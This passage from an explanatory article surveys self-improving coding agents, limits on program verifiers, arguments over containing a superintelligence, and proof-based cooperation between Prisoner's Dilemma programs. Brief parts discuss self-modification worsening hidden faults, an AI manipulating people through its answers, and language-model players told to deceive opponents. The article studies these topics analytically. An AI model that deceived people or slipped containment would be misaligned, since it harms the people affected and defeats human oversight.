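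4. Test the child, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Testing happens in stages to save money. A child first tries 10 tasks, which show whether it works at all. If it does, it tries another 50. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents then try 140 more.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two sets of tests. SWE-bench contains tasks that require changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot contains smaller tasks in several programming languages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the starting agent and by the best agent found in each run:

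| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, using the agent found on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, using the agent found on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

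The fall from 38.0 to 30.7 on Polyglot is expected when a system picks the best of many agents on only 50 tasks, since some agents do well by luck. The last four rows are better evidence of real improvement, because they use a different model or set of tests from the search. The agent found on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent found on Polyglot, but the latter showed only a small gain on SWE-bench.

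The starting agent was deliberately basic, with one tool for running commands and another that could only view or replace whole files. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, from Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, lists among the improvements finer editing tools, a step for checking changes, a way of producing several solutions and choosing the best, and a record of failed attempts. These are sensible features that human engineers might have added. The program's best agent scored about the same on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, and lower than the leading closed-source agents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

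Zhang and colleagues also made two comparison runs on each benchmark. In one, the starting agent, never an improved one, wrote the modifications. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The other run kept no archive and always modified the latest version that could still edit code, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system outscored both runs on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of its best agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

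The second comparison shows that keeping an archive is better than always keeping the latest version, even when that version is worse. It doesn't show that an archive is better than always keeping the best version so far. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which another group built in 2025, roughly follows this best-so-far rule. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), its best agent so far makes the next modification. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17 to 53 per cent on a random selection of SWE-bench tasks. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine attempted different tasks, so this doesn't show which rule is better, but it shows that large gains are possible without the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

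The Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites less of itself than Schmidhuber's design allows, because its agents can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks used to test the agents leave out properties such as safety, self-modification could make hidden faults worse with each generation. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and reported no harmful behaviour.

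### The Huxley-Gödel Machine and later systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks is also good at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent with a modest score on such tasks may have excellent descendants, and one with a high score may have poor ones.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40 per cent of the tasks and its children solve 35 and 38 per cent, while agent B solves 30 per cent and its children solve 42 and 45 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule favours A because its own score is higher, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule favours B because its children have done better.

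According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure for every agent could simulate the original Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so a real system has to estimate it from the descendants it has tested, and in effect this estimate replaces the proof about later rewrites.

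Wang and colleagues developed an agent on SWE-bench using the model GPT-5 mini, then tested it with GPT-5 on a related set of tasks. It matched the best officially checked results of agents designed by people. They call this human-level performance, but the comparison is with those agents, not with human programmers.

Later systems have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* quotes 56.7 per cent for Wang and colleagues on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 78.3 per cent for a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues on a set with the same name. The systems used different language models, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from better self-modification. The same paper describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite only if it passes a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder for a rewrite to succeed by fitting the visible tests.

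Other work changes how the search proceeds. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) proposes what its title calls "comparative evolution". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* describes Dream-RSI, which leaves the coding agent unchanged and improves the rules for exploring by testing them on records of earlier searches. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps those rules fixed.

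### Why these systems gave up proof

Zhang and colleagues write that proving most changes beneficial is "impossible in practice" without restrictive assumptions about the system. They don't appeal to incompleteness or to Löb's theorem. Their example is a coding agent that gets an extra testing tool. Whether the tool helps depends on how the language model was trained and on the tasks, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) similarly says that practical systems in general replace "intractable proof obligations" with tests.

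So the stated reason is that useful proofs are out of practical reach, partly because of the computation needed to find them and partly because of missing information. If 200 tasks and every random choice are fixed, the number of tasks an agent solves is the result of a finite calculation, and PA could prove the answer. But the obvious way to find the proof is to run the agent on the tasks, which already gives the answer. How well the agent will do on next year's tasks depends on what those tasks are, and no axioms describe them. A stronger theory of arithmetic would not help with this, although more tests might.

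A program that gives up proof does need to explore, in the sense of trying new methods. Zhang and colleagues keep the archive because a search guided only by test results can get stuck with an agent that no small change improves, even though a better design exists. A Gödel machine with sound axioms would switch only after proving that switching now was better than searching longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such proof, so it keeps returning to agents that look worse than its best one. It would have to do this even if a program could in principle answer every question about its future versions but took too long to do so.

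## Certifying the behaviour of other programs

A Gödel machine has to approve programs it wrote itself, but most software comes from someone else. A verifier is a program that reads the text of another program and outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know", where "well-behaved" means that the program halts on every input. Since the halting problem is undecidable, a verifier that never makes a mistake must sometimes output "don't know". *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) adds that such a verifier must do so for some programs that its own users can easily prove well-behaved.

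### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan define three properties:

- A verifier is accurate if every answer it gives, other than "don't know", is correct. If it makes random choices, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people trusts a verifier if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. They may base this on a proof or on tests, and they may be mistaken.
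- A verifier is human-level if, whenever a person can prove the right answer about a program, the verifier has some chance of giving that answer.

Their theorem is that no verifier is accurate, trusted and human-level. The simplest case is a verifier A that makes no random choices and always finishes. Let Contrary be a program that ignores its input and does the following:

1. Obtain its own text and run A on it.
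2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, halt.

If A output "well-behaved", Contrary would loop and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore doesn't output this, so Contrary reaches step 3 and halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this that Contrary is well-behaved, but A can only output "don't know".

In this case we don't need to trust A, because we can run Contrary and watch it halt. A can't do the same, since a full run of Contrary includes a full run of A and takes longer than A's own run.

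The general case has to allow for a verifier that runs forever on some programs, because Contrary would then get stuck at step 1. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this by having their program read a record of the verifier's run instead of running the verifier. Call the program Auditor. Its input is a program P and a text R:

1. Check whether R is a complete, step-by-step record of A running on P. If it isn't, halt.
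2. If the record ends in anything other than "well-behaved", halt.
3. Otherwise, run P on the input (P, R) and output the result with the word "Not" in front.

If A is accurate, Auditor halts on every input. The first two steps only involve reading a finite text. Auditor reaches step 3 only if A has certified P, so P halts on every input, including (P, R).

Suppose A could certify Auditor, and let R be the record of that run. On the input (Auditor, R), Auditor reaches step 3 and runs itself again on the same input, so it never halts. Auditor would then not be well-behaved, so an accurate A never certifies it. The argument applies to any record A could produce, so it also covers verifiers that make random choices.

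### What trust adds

The argument proves the statement "if A is accurate, then Auditor is well-behaved". Every step is elementary, so a verifier that searches for proofs could prove it too. Its users can conclude that Auditor is well-behaved only because they also assume that A is accurate. If A made the same assumption about itself and acted on it, it would certify Auditor and thereby become inaccurate. A machine that knows its own code has the same difficulty with the claim that everything it knows is true.

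The users' conclusion is only as reliable as their assumption. Suppose they trust A because it made no mistakes on a million test programs. This is good evidence but not a proof, and if a bug makes A certify Auditor, their conclusion will be false.

We could also write a new verifier that outputs "well-behaved" when given Auditor's text and otherwise behaves like A. If A is accurate, so is the new verifier. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly reply that the new verifier has its own Auditor, but people are in a similar position. A program could email its own text to an engineer called Ana, loop forever if she replies "well-behaved" within a week, and otherwise halt. Ana can't correctly give that reply, but colleagues who trust her can work out that the program halts. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their aim differs from Lucas and Penrose's, and that they aren't arguing that human reasoning is strictly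 superior.

The theorem also doesn't determine how often a verifier must output "don't know". A verifier that gives this answer about every program is accurate but useless, while another might give a definite answer about nearly every program that people actually write. Any accurate verifier must still output "don't know" for infinitely many programs, because if there were only finitely many, we could add a table of the missing answers and solve the halting problem. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs which consult the system checking them may become plausible once such systems are general-purpose.

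### Deadlines, harm and probabilities

Whether a program halts within T steps is decidable, since we can run it for T steps and see. Panigrahy and Sharan show that a verifier A may still need nearly T steps to answer a question that a person can settle in a few lines. Let Late be a program that runs A to determine whether Late halts within T steps. If A outputs "no", Late halts; otherwise it loops forever.

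If A is accurate, Late doesn't halt within T steps, because it halts only after A outputs "no", and halting in time would make that answer wrong. This proof is equally short for every T. But if Late takes 50 steps more than A, and A outputs "no" in fewer than T − 50 steps, Late halts in fewer than T steps and A is wrong. If T is a trillion, A therefore needs almost a trillion steps. A verifier that simulates Late for the full T steps and then outputs "no" is correct, because Late then takes more than T steps to halt.

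The same result applies to finding a route. Suppose each configuration of a program is a place on a map, with a road to the next configuration. The program then halts in time exactly when a certain place can be reached. On a map with T places, a route-finder may need nearly T steps to establish that there is no route, even when there is a short proof.

One objection to applying these results to real computers is that their memory is finite, which makes halting decidable in theory. A computer with only 1,000 bits (125 bytes) of memory and no input has 2^1000 possible configurations. If it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a configuration and will never halt, but waiting to find out could take about 10^301 steps. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that halting is decidable in theory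 for real computers, but argue that a useful limit would be more like 2^80 steps.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend their theorem to the other properties that Rice's theorem covers. For harm, the program runs A on its own text, does something harmful if A outputs "harmless", and otherwise does nothing. This assumes that A always finishes and that running A is not itself harmful. If A is accurate, it never outputs "harmless" for this program, so the program does nothing and is harmless. A user who refuses to run anything that A hasn't certified loses very little by refusing this program.

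They also consider verifiers that are only approximately right. Such a verifier makes random choices, and it is calibrated if, whenever it outputs "halts" with probability p above 0, the program halts with probability within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". This condition applies to each program separately, whereas the calibration of a logical inductor concerns long sequences of statements.

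Given a calibrated verifier A that always finishes, they construct a program that runs A on the program's own text again and again. It tries to establish, with 99 per cent confidence, whether A outputs "halts" more than half the time. If so, it loops forever, and if not, it halts. There are three ways for p to be above 0:

- If p is more than 0.5, the program halts with probability at most 0.01.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the program usually never reaches a conclusion, and it halts with probability at most 0.1.
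- If p is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

In each case the true probability is more than 0.25 away from p. So A never outputs "halts", although the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

Panigrahy and Sharan's proof shows only that A never outputs "halts", not that it must output "don't know" every time, as they conclude. A could output "does not halt" with probability 0.2 and still count as calibrated, because the true probability of not halting is at most 0.01, which is within 0.25 of 0.2. Their main conclusion still holds, because A never gives the right answer.

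### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, draw a more sweeping conclusion from the halting problem. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a machine smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. To contain one, we would have to stop it whenever running it would harm people and let it run otherwise. This requires a program that can tell which runs are harmful.

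No program can always determine whether another program will act harmfully, for the same reason that Rice's theorem holds. Given any program P and input x, we could write a new program that runs P on x in isolation and then carries out some harmful action. The new program would act harmfully exactly when P halts on x, so a program that always recognised harmful behaviour would solve the halting problem.

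*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, accepts that no procedure can predict the consequences of running every possible program. But people routinely predict some consequences of running a specific program, and can write programs to be easier to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to rule out this reply by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input and can perform at least one harmful action. The input to even one such machine may then contain any program. CSER answers that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

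A machine could run arbitrary programs and still be safe. The proof relies on the assumption that no program P can hurt anyone while it runs in isolation, and we can know this without deciding whether P halts. Harm is undecidable in the proof only because the harmful action comes after a computation with no time limit. But isolation is harder to achieve for a machine that talks to people. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky suggesting that an AI that only answers questions might still manipulate the people who read its answers.

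Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment also requires the guard to let every harmless program run. Without that requirement, a guard could run only the programs it had certified and refuse the rest. They say the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true of a guard that must always answer yes or no, but all its errors could be refusals of harmless programs. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, conclude that theorems of this kind rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. That conclusion is too strong for the same reason. Brcic and Yampolskiy also warn that some impossibility theorems rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use.

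Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment with the Busy Beaver problem, and suggest that a superintelligence would be harder to analyse because it is so much larger. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether about 40 five-state machines halt, but the proof of the value of S(5) has since settled all of them. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. A program with a million lines that each print one word obviously halts, while nobody has proved whether the six-state Antihydra does.

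*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes the related claim that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. But a programming language that can express undecidable questions can also express programs whose behaviour is easy to prove.

### Programs that are easy to check

Every program halts in a programming language whose only loops have the form "repeat n times", where the program fixes n before the loop starts. To certify that a program halts, a verifier therefore only has to check that the program's text follows the language's rules. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems on this principle, starting with parts that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

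One of their examples is a neural network with a fixed number of layers. It performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always halts. Because its input has a fixed size, we could in principle check its output on every input. But even black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels allow 2^784 inputs, or about 10^236.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the system produces it. A second program, the judge, tests whether the output is acceptable, and the system replaces any output that fails with one known to pass. As long as the network and the judge both halt, every output the system returns passes the test, and nobody has to check all the inputs beforehand.

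Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model generates text one piece at a time until it produces an end marker. That marker might never come, so developers stop the model after a fixed number of pieces. If an agent keeps calling the model until a task is finished, the whole system may still run forever. Melo and colleagues propose a step counter for the whole system, or a built-in mechanism that eventually forces the system into a final state.

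A system that halts may still behave badly. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting only makes other properties decidable, and that the same methods could produce a provably misaligned system. The filter also can't be more reliable than the judge, and they consider defining the judge the main practical difficulty.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted classes of programs as a way to contain a superintelligence. They say existing verification methods suit tasks such as train scheduling, but not problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. A restricted language does leave out some programs that always halt. To see this for the simple language above, number its programs that turn one number into another. Let D be the program that, given n, runs program number n on n and adds 1 to the result. D always halts, because every program in the language does, but its output on n differs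 from that of program number n, so D can't be in the language. The same argument works for any such language whose programs all halt.

The missing programs need not matter in practice. If a program has to finish by a known deadline, we can rewrite it with a loop that stops at the deadline. An AI that has a day to plan a response to an epidemic loses nothing useful if we guarantee that it stops after a day. Guaranteeing that the plan will work is much harder, because that depends on facts about the disease.

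Another way to reduce the verifier's work is to ask whoever supplies a program to supply a proof as well, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose this in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Data centres would run an AI program only if it had a safety certificate, and machines that make DNA would not operate without a proof of safety. But proving that a DNA sequence is safe requires an exact description of which sequences are dangerous, and a proof-checker can't supply one.

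The proofs are becoming easier to produce. An undated talk, *Provably Safe AI*, describes tests in which people wrote only an exact specification and AI systems wrote both the program and the proof. The systems succeeded in 27 per cent of cases in Lean, 44 per cent in Rust and 82 per cent in Dafny, a language designed for verification.

A practical verifier therefore can't give a definite, correct answer about every program, and it can't certify some programs that consult it. But it can avoid errors by answering "don't know", and it can certify every program in a suitably restricted class.

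If a verifier returns "don't know", the user may run the program in isolation for a limited time. This is exploration in the sense of trying actions to learn their effects, and it may be worthwhile even when the question is decidable, if working out the answer would take too long. The user may also try a different verifier, which is exploration in the sense of trying new methods. Here undecidability does give a reason to explore, because no single accurate verifier can settle every program. The user can often avoid both by asking the supplier for a version that comes with a proof.

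## Prisoner's Dilemma players that read each other's source code

A verifier only has to report on another program. Two programs may also have to deal with each other, each choosing its action according to what it can establish about the other. The standard setting for this is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's first:

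| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one unit more than cooperating. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. They play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

In the source-code version, two people each submit a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs a move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither person could earn more by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which both cooperate.

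### Exact copies and endless simulation

CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot earns at most 1, so a pair of CliqueBots is an equilibrium.

This kind of cooperation is fragile. Adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect, and a CliqueBot written in Python defects against one written in C++. CliqueBot could include a list of other acceptable source texts, but the list would cover only programs that somebody had thought of beforehand.

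A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy its move. This works against a program that always makes the same move. But when two such simulators play each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever outputs a move.

### FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues use proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates with a program X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

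When FairBot plays another FairBot, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Mutual defection looks consistent, since there would then be no proof of cooperation to find, but mutual cooperation looks consistent too. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

Löb's theorem shows that the two FairBots cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. As before, □A means that PA proves A.

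1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains proofs of both parts, so PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Together these give □(A and B) → (A and B), which PA therefore proves.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot can therefore find the proof it needs. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for the Gödel machine because PA cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Here PA can prove line 3 because the programs cooperate when they find a proof of cooperation, so a proof that they cooperate leads them to do so.

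The argument depends on the rule that the programs follow, not their exact text, so two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. They cooperate even if their theories contradict each other, as when one uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent" and the other uses PA plus "PA is consistent".

The outcome depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with long enough searches defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than FairBot. A proof of defection would make them defect, so by the same argument such a proof exists.

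### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. They compare it to a person with a cold infecting friends to reward the virus for not mutating into a form that would make the person much sicker.

Their PrudentBot cooperates with X only if it meets two conditions:

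- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

Against DefectBot, the first condition fails because PA proves no false statement about DefectBot's move, so both defect. Against CooperateBot, the second condition fails because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and earns 3.

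PrudentBot needs the stronger theory, PA+1, for its match against FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA does prove that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would give a contradiction. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove but PA+1 can. PA can also verify that PA+1 proves it. Only PrudentBot's first condition remains, which puts the two programs in the same position as two FairBots, so they cooperate.

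Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason, since PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it could not prove this about its own copy, and the two would defect. The payoffs, with the row program's first, are:

| | DefectBot | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

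Some test like this, of X against a third program, is necessary to tell FairBot from CooperateBot. Suppose an agent's move depends only on what PA proves about its opponent's move against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, just as it proves that CooperateBot cooperates. The agent therefore can't distinguish the two and must cooperate with both.

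### Why a program can work out these matches

By Rice's theorem, no program can determine the outcome of every match. FairBot doesn't always finish, because its search for a proof runs forever if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues therefore define their agents as formulas of arithmetic, and an agent cooperates if its formula is true of its opponent.

A program can still compute the outcome of a match between modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on whether certain statements are provable, and these statements concern only its opponent's moves against it and against simpler modal agents. Provability logic, which uses "and", "or", "not" and □ ("it is provable that"), can describe such a match. Unlike arithmetic, provability logic is decidable, so a program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem.

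One way to do the calculation is in levels. At level 0, count every statement as provable, including contradictions. At each later level, count a statement as provable if it was true at all the earlier levels. The agents' moves eventually stop changing, and the moves they settle on are the real ones. We read "PA+1 proves A" as "PA proves that if PA is consistent, then A". Under these rules, "PA is consistent" is false at level 0 and true from level 1 on. The table gives the first player's move, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

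| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

In the last row, PrudentBot's second condition concerns the statement "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". That statement is true at level 0 only because "PA is consistent" is false there. It is false at level 1, so PrudentBot defects from level 2 on.

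The outcomes are computable because the class of programs is restricted, as in programming languages where every program halts. CliqueBot is outside this class because its move depends on its opponent's exact text.

### Searches with a length limit

A FairBot that runs on a real computer must eventually stop searching for a proof. Critch's version checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates. Löb's theorem alone no longer guarantees cooperation, because the proof it supplies might be longer than k characters.

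Critch proves a version of the theorem for this case. Suppose p(k) is a statement about the number k, and the theory proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then there is a number K such that the theory proves p(k) for every k greater than K. Taking p(k) to be "two FairBots with limit k cooperate" shows that they cooperate once k is large enough.

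The proof fits within the limit because a single argument covers all large k. Applying it to a particular k mostly requires writing k down, and even a billion takes only ten digits. Critch's theorem also covers two differently written programs with different limits, if both limits are large and each program searches further when its opponent's text is longer.

Critch and colleagues point out that a CUPOD with a proof limit of 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot, because no useful proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it defects.

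PrudentBot is harder to adapt, because it must prove that another program's search fails. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a stronger theory no longer helps here and only a higher limit would. For each n, PA proves that none of its proofs of up to n characters reaches a contradiction, but nobody knows whether PA can prove this in as few as about n characters. Duclaux and colleagues therefore leave several matches open.

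Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when a FairBot meets a CUPOD with the same limit on proof length, and Duclaux and colleagues settled it. In the theory they use, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot into CUPOD and CUPOD into FairBot, so their proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate while CUPOD defected, which cannot happen because FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects, CUPOD cooperates, and FairBot earns 3. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result in Lean, using about 159,000 lines mostly written by language models.

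### Simulation with a random stop

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) shows how programs can simulate each other without an infinite regress. Its ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the move.

When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them cooperates outright, and every earlier program in the chain then copies it. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 runs on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

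An opponent of the ε-grounded FairBot does best by always cooperating. If the opponent raises its chance of cooperating by 10 percentage points, it loses 0.1 units on average, but the FairBot becomes 9.5 points more likely to cooperate, which gains the opponent 0.19 units. The same holds for any ε below one half, so two such programs are an equilibrium.

Small changes to the rule can spoil this. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* argues that NicerBot, a program that cooperates with a probability ε higher than its opponent's, is not a best response to itself. With ε = 0.05, NicerBot always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time. That opponent earns 2.05 on average, more than the 2 it would earn by always cooperating.

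Oesterheld's random cooperation resembles epsilon-exploration, but its only purpose is to end the regress, and the program learns nothing from it. Against DefectBot, the program still cooperates 5 per cent of the time and gets nothing when it does.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. If the proof-based program cooperates, the ε-grounded one is certain to cooperate too, either outright or by copying its opponent's move, so Löb's theorem applies again.

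With more than two players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε each, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so a single simulation leads to an average of about 600 in the tenth round.

### Other opponents, other equilibria and opaque programs

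No program does best against every opponent, because somebody can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues show that this problem arises even among modal agents. Their TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. They doubt that opponents like TrollBot would arise naturally, but they have no formal criterion that excludes them.

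Even when cooperation is possible, people may not submit cooperative programs, since two DefectBots are still an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues studied a library of eight programs and found three groups of equilibria. In one, both players always cooperate and earn 2. In another, both always defect and earn 0. The third has a single symmetric equilibrium, in which the players cooperate with each other 11 times out of 18 and earn 1.5 on average. Every fully cooperative equilibrium used the length-limited FairBot at least one time in nine.

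In simulations where programs with higher payoffs grew more common, every population became fully cooperative, but with a library of ten programs, 97.5 per cent did. These results give some reason to expect cooperation, but they depend on which programs are in the library.

All of this assumes that the players can understand each other's source code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. If so, sharing the network's code and weights would not be enough for FairBot.

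Duclaux and colleagues also consider players with partial information. Each program receives a probability for each program its opponent might be, and cooperates if the total probability of those it would cooperate with is above a threshold. When the threshold was 0.8 and the information came from the programs' behaviour, full cooperation was an equilibrium only if the information removed at least 48 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent. With a threshold of 0.5, 14 per cent was enough, and with a threshold of 1 the programs needed complete information. If players can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, both defect in every equilibrium, as in the ordinary game.

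### Language models that read and write strategies

In a 2013 tournament, entrants submitted arbitrary programs that received each other's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models can now read such programs without proving anything about them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict from the code of 239 existing strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84 per cent with every name scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices. All the models date from 2025 or earlier,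 so current ones may do better. But the test is easier than FairBot's task, because an opponent that always cooperates ignores the other player's code, so there is no regress of each program predicting the other.

Glass uses strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. One player sees the other's strategy, then either shares an endowment equally or keeps it all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the deciding player's strategy required. Each of nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. The winner, Mirror, shares with any strategy that would share with it. It received a share from eight of the nine, while the strategy that always takes everything received a share from one and came last.

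When Mirror meets its own copy, its text allows both sharing and taking, just as two FairBots seemed able to either cooperate or defect. Löb's theorem rules out defection for the FairBots, but Mirror's outcome depends on the judgment of the model reading its text. The model chose sharing, but a different reader could choose taking.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for both players. In each of ten independent runs, the players wrote ten successive programs, and each could study its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Each program played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid. The researchers instructed some players simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

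The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a changing population, the plain payoff-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest players and a population of deceptive ones were both stable.

The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first of the ten versions, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and mostly turned into variants of tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves. When writing new programs, the models still responded to the code they had seen. A second model, acting as judge, found no link to the opponent's previous program in only 9.9 per cent of cases. Because each match lasted ten rounds, the programs could cooperate without proving anything about each other. The experiment therefore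 doesn't show whether language models can achieve FairBot's kind of cooperation in a game played only once.

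## Players who learn to predict each other

Players who can't read each other's code can still watch each other's moves and try to predict the next one. Matching pennies is a simple game for studying this. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the coins match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. They play repeatedly and see every move.

### A predictor and its opposite

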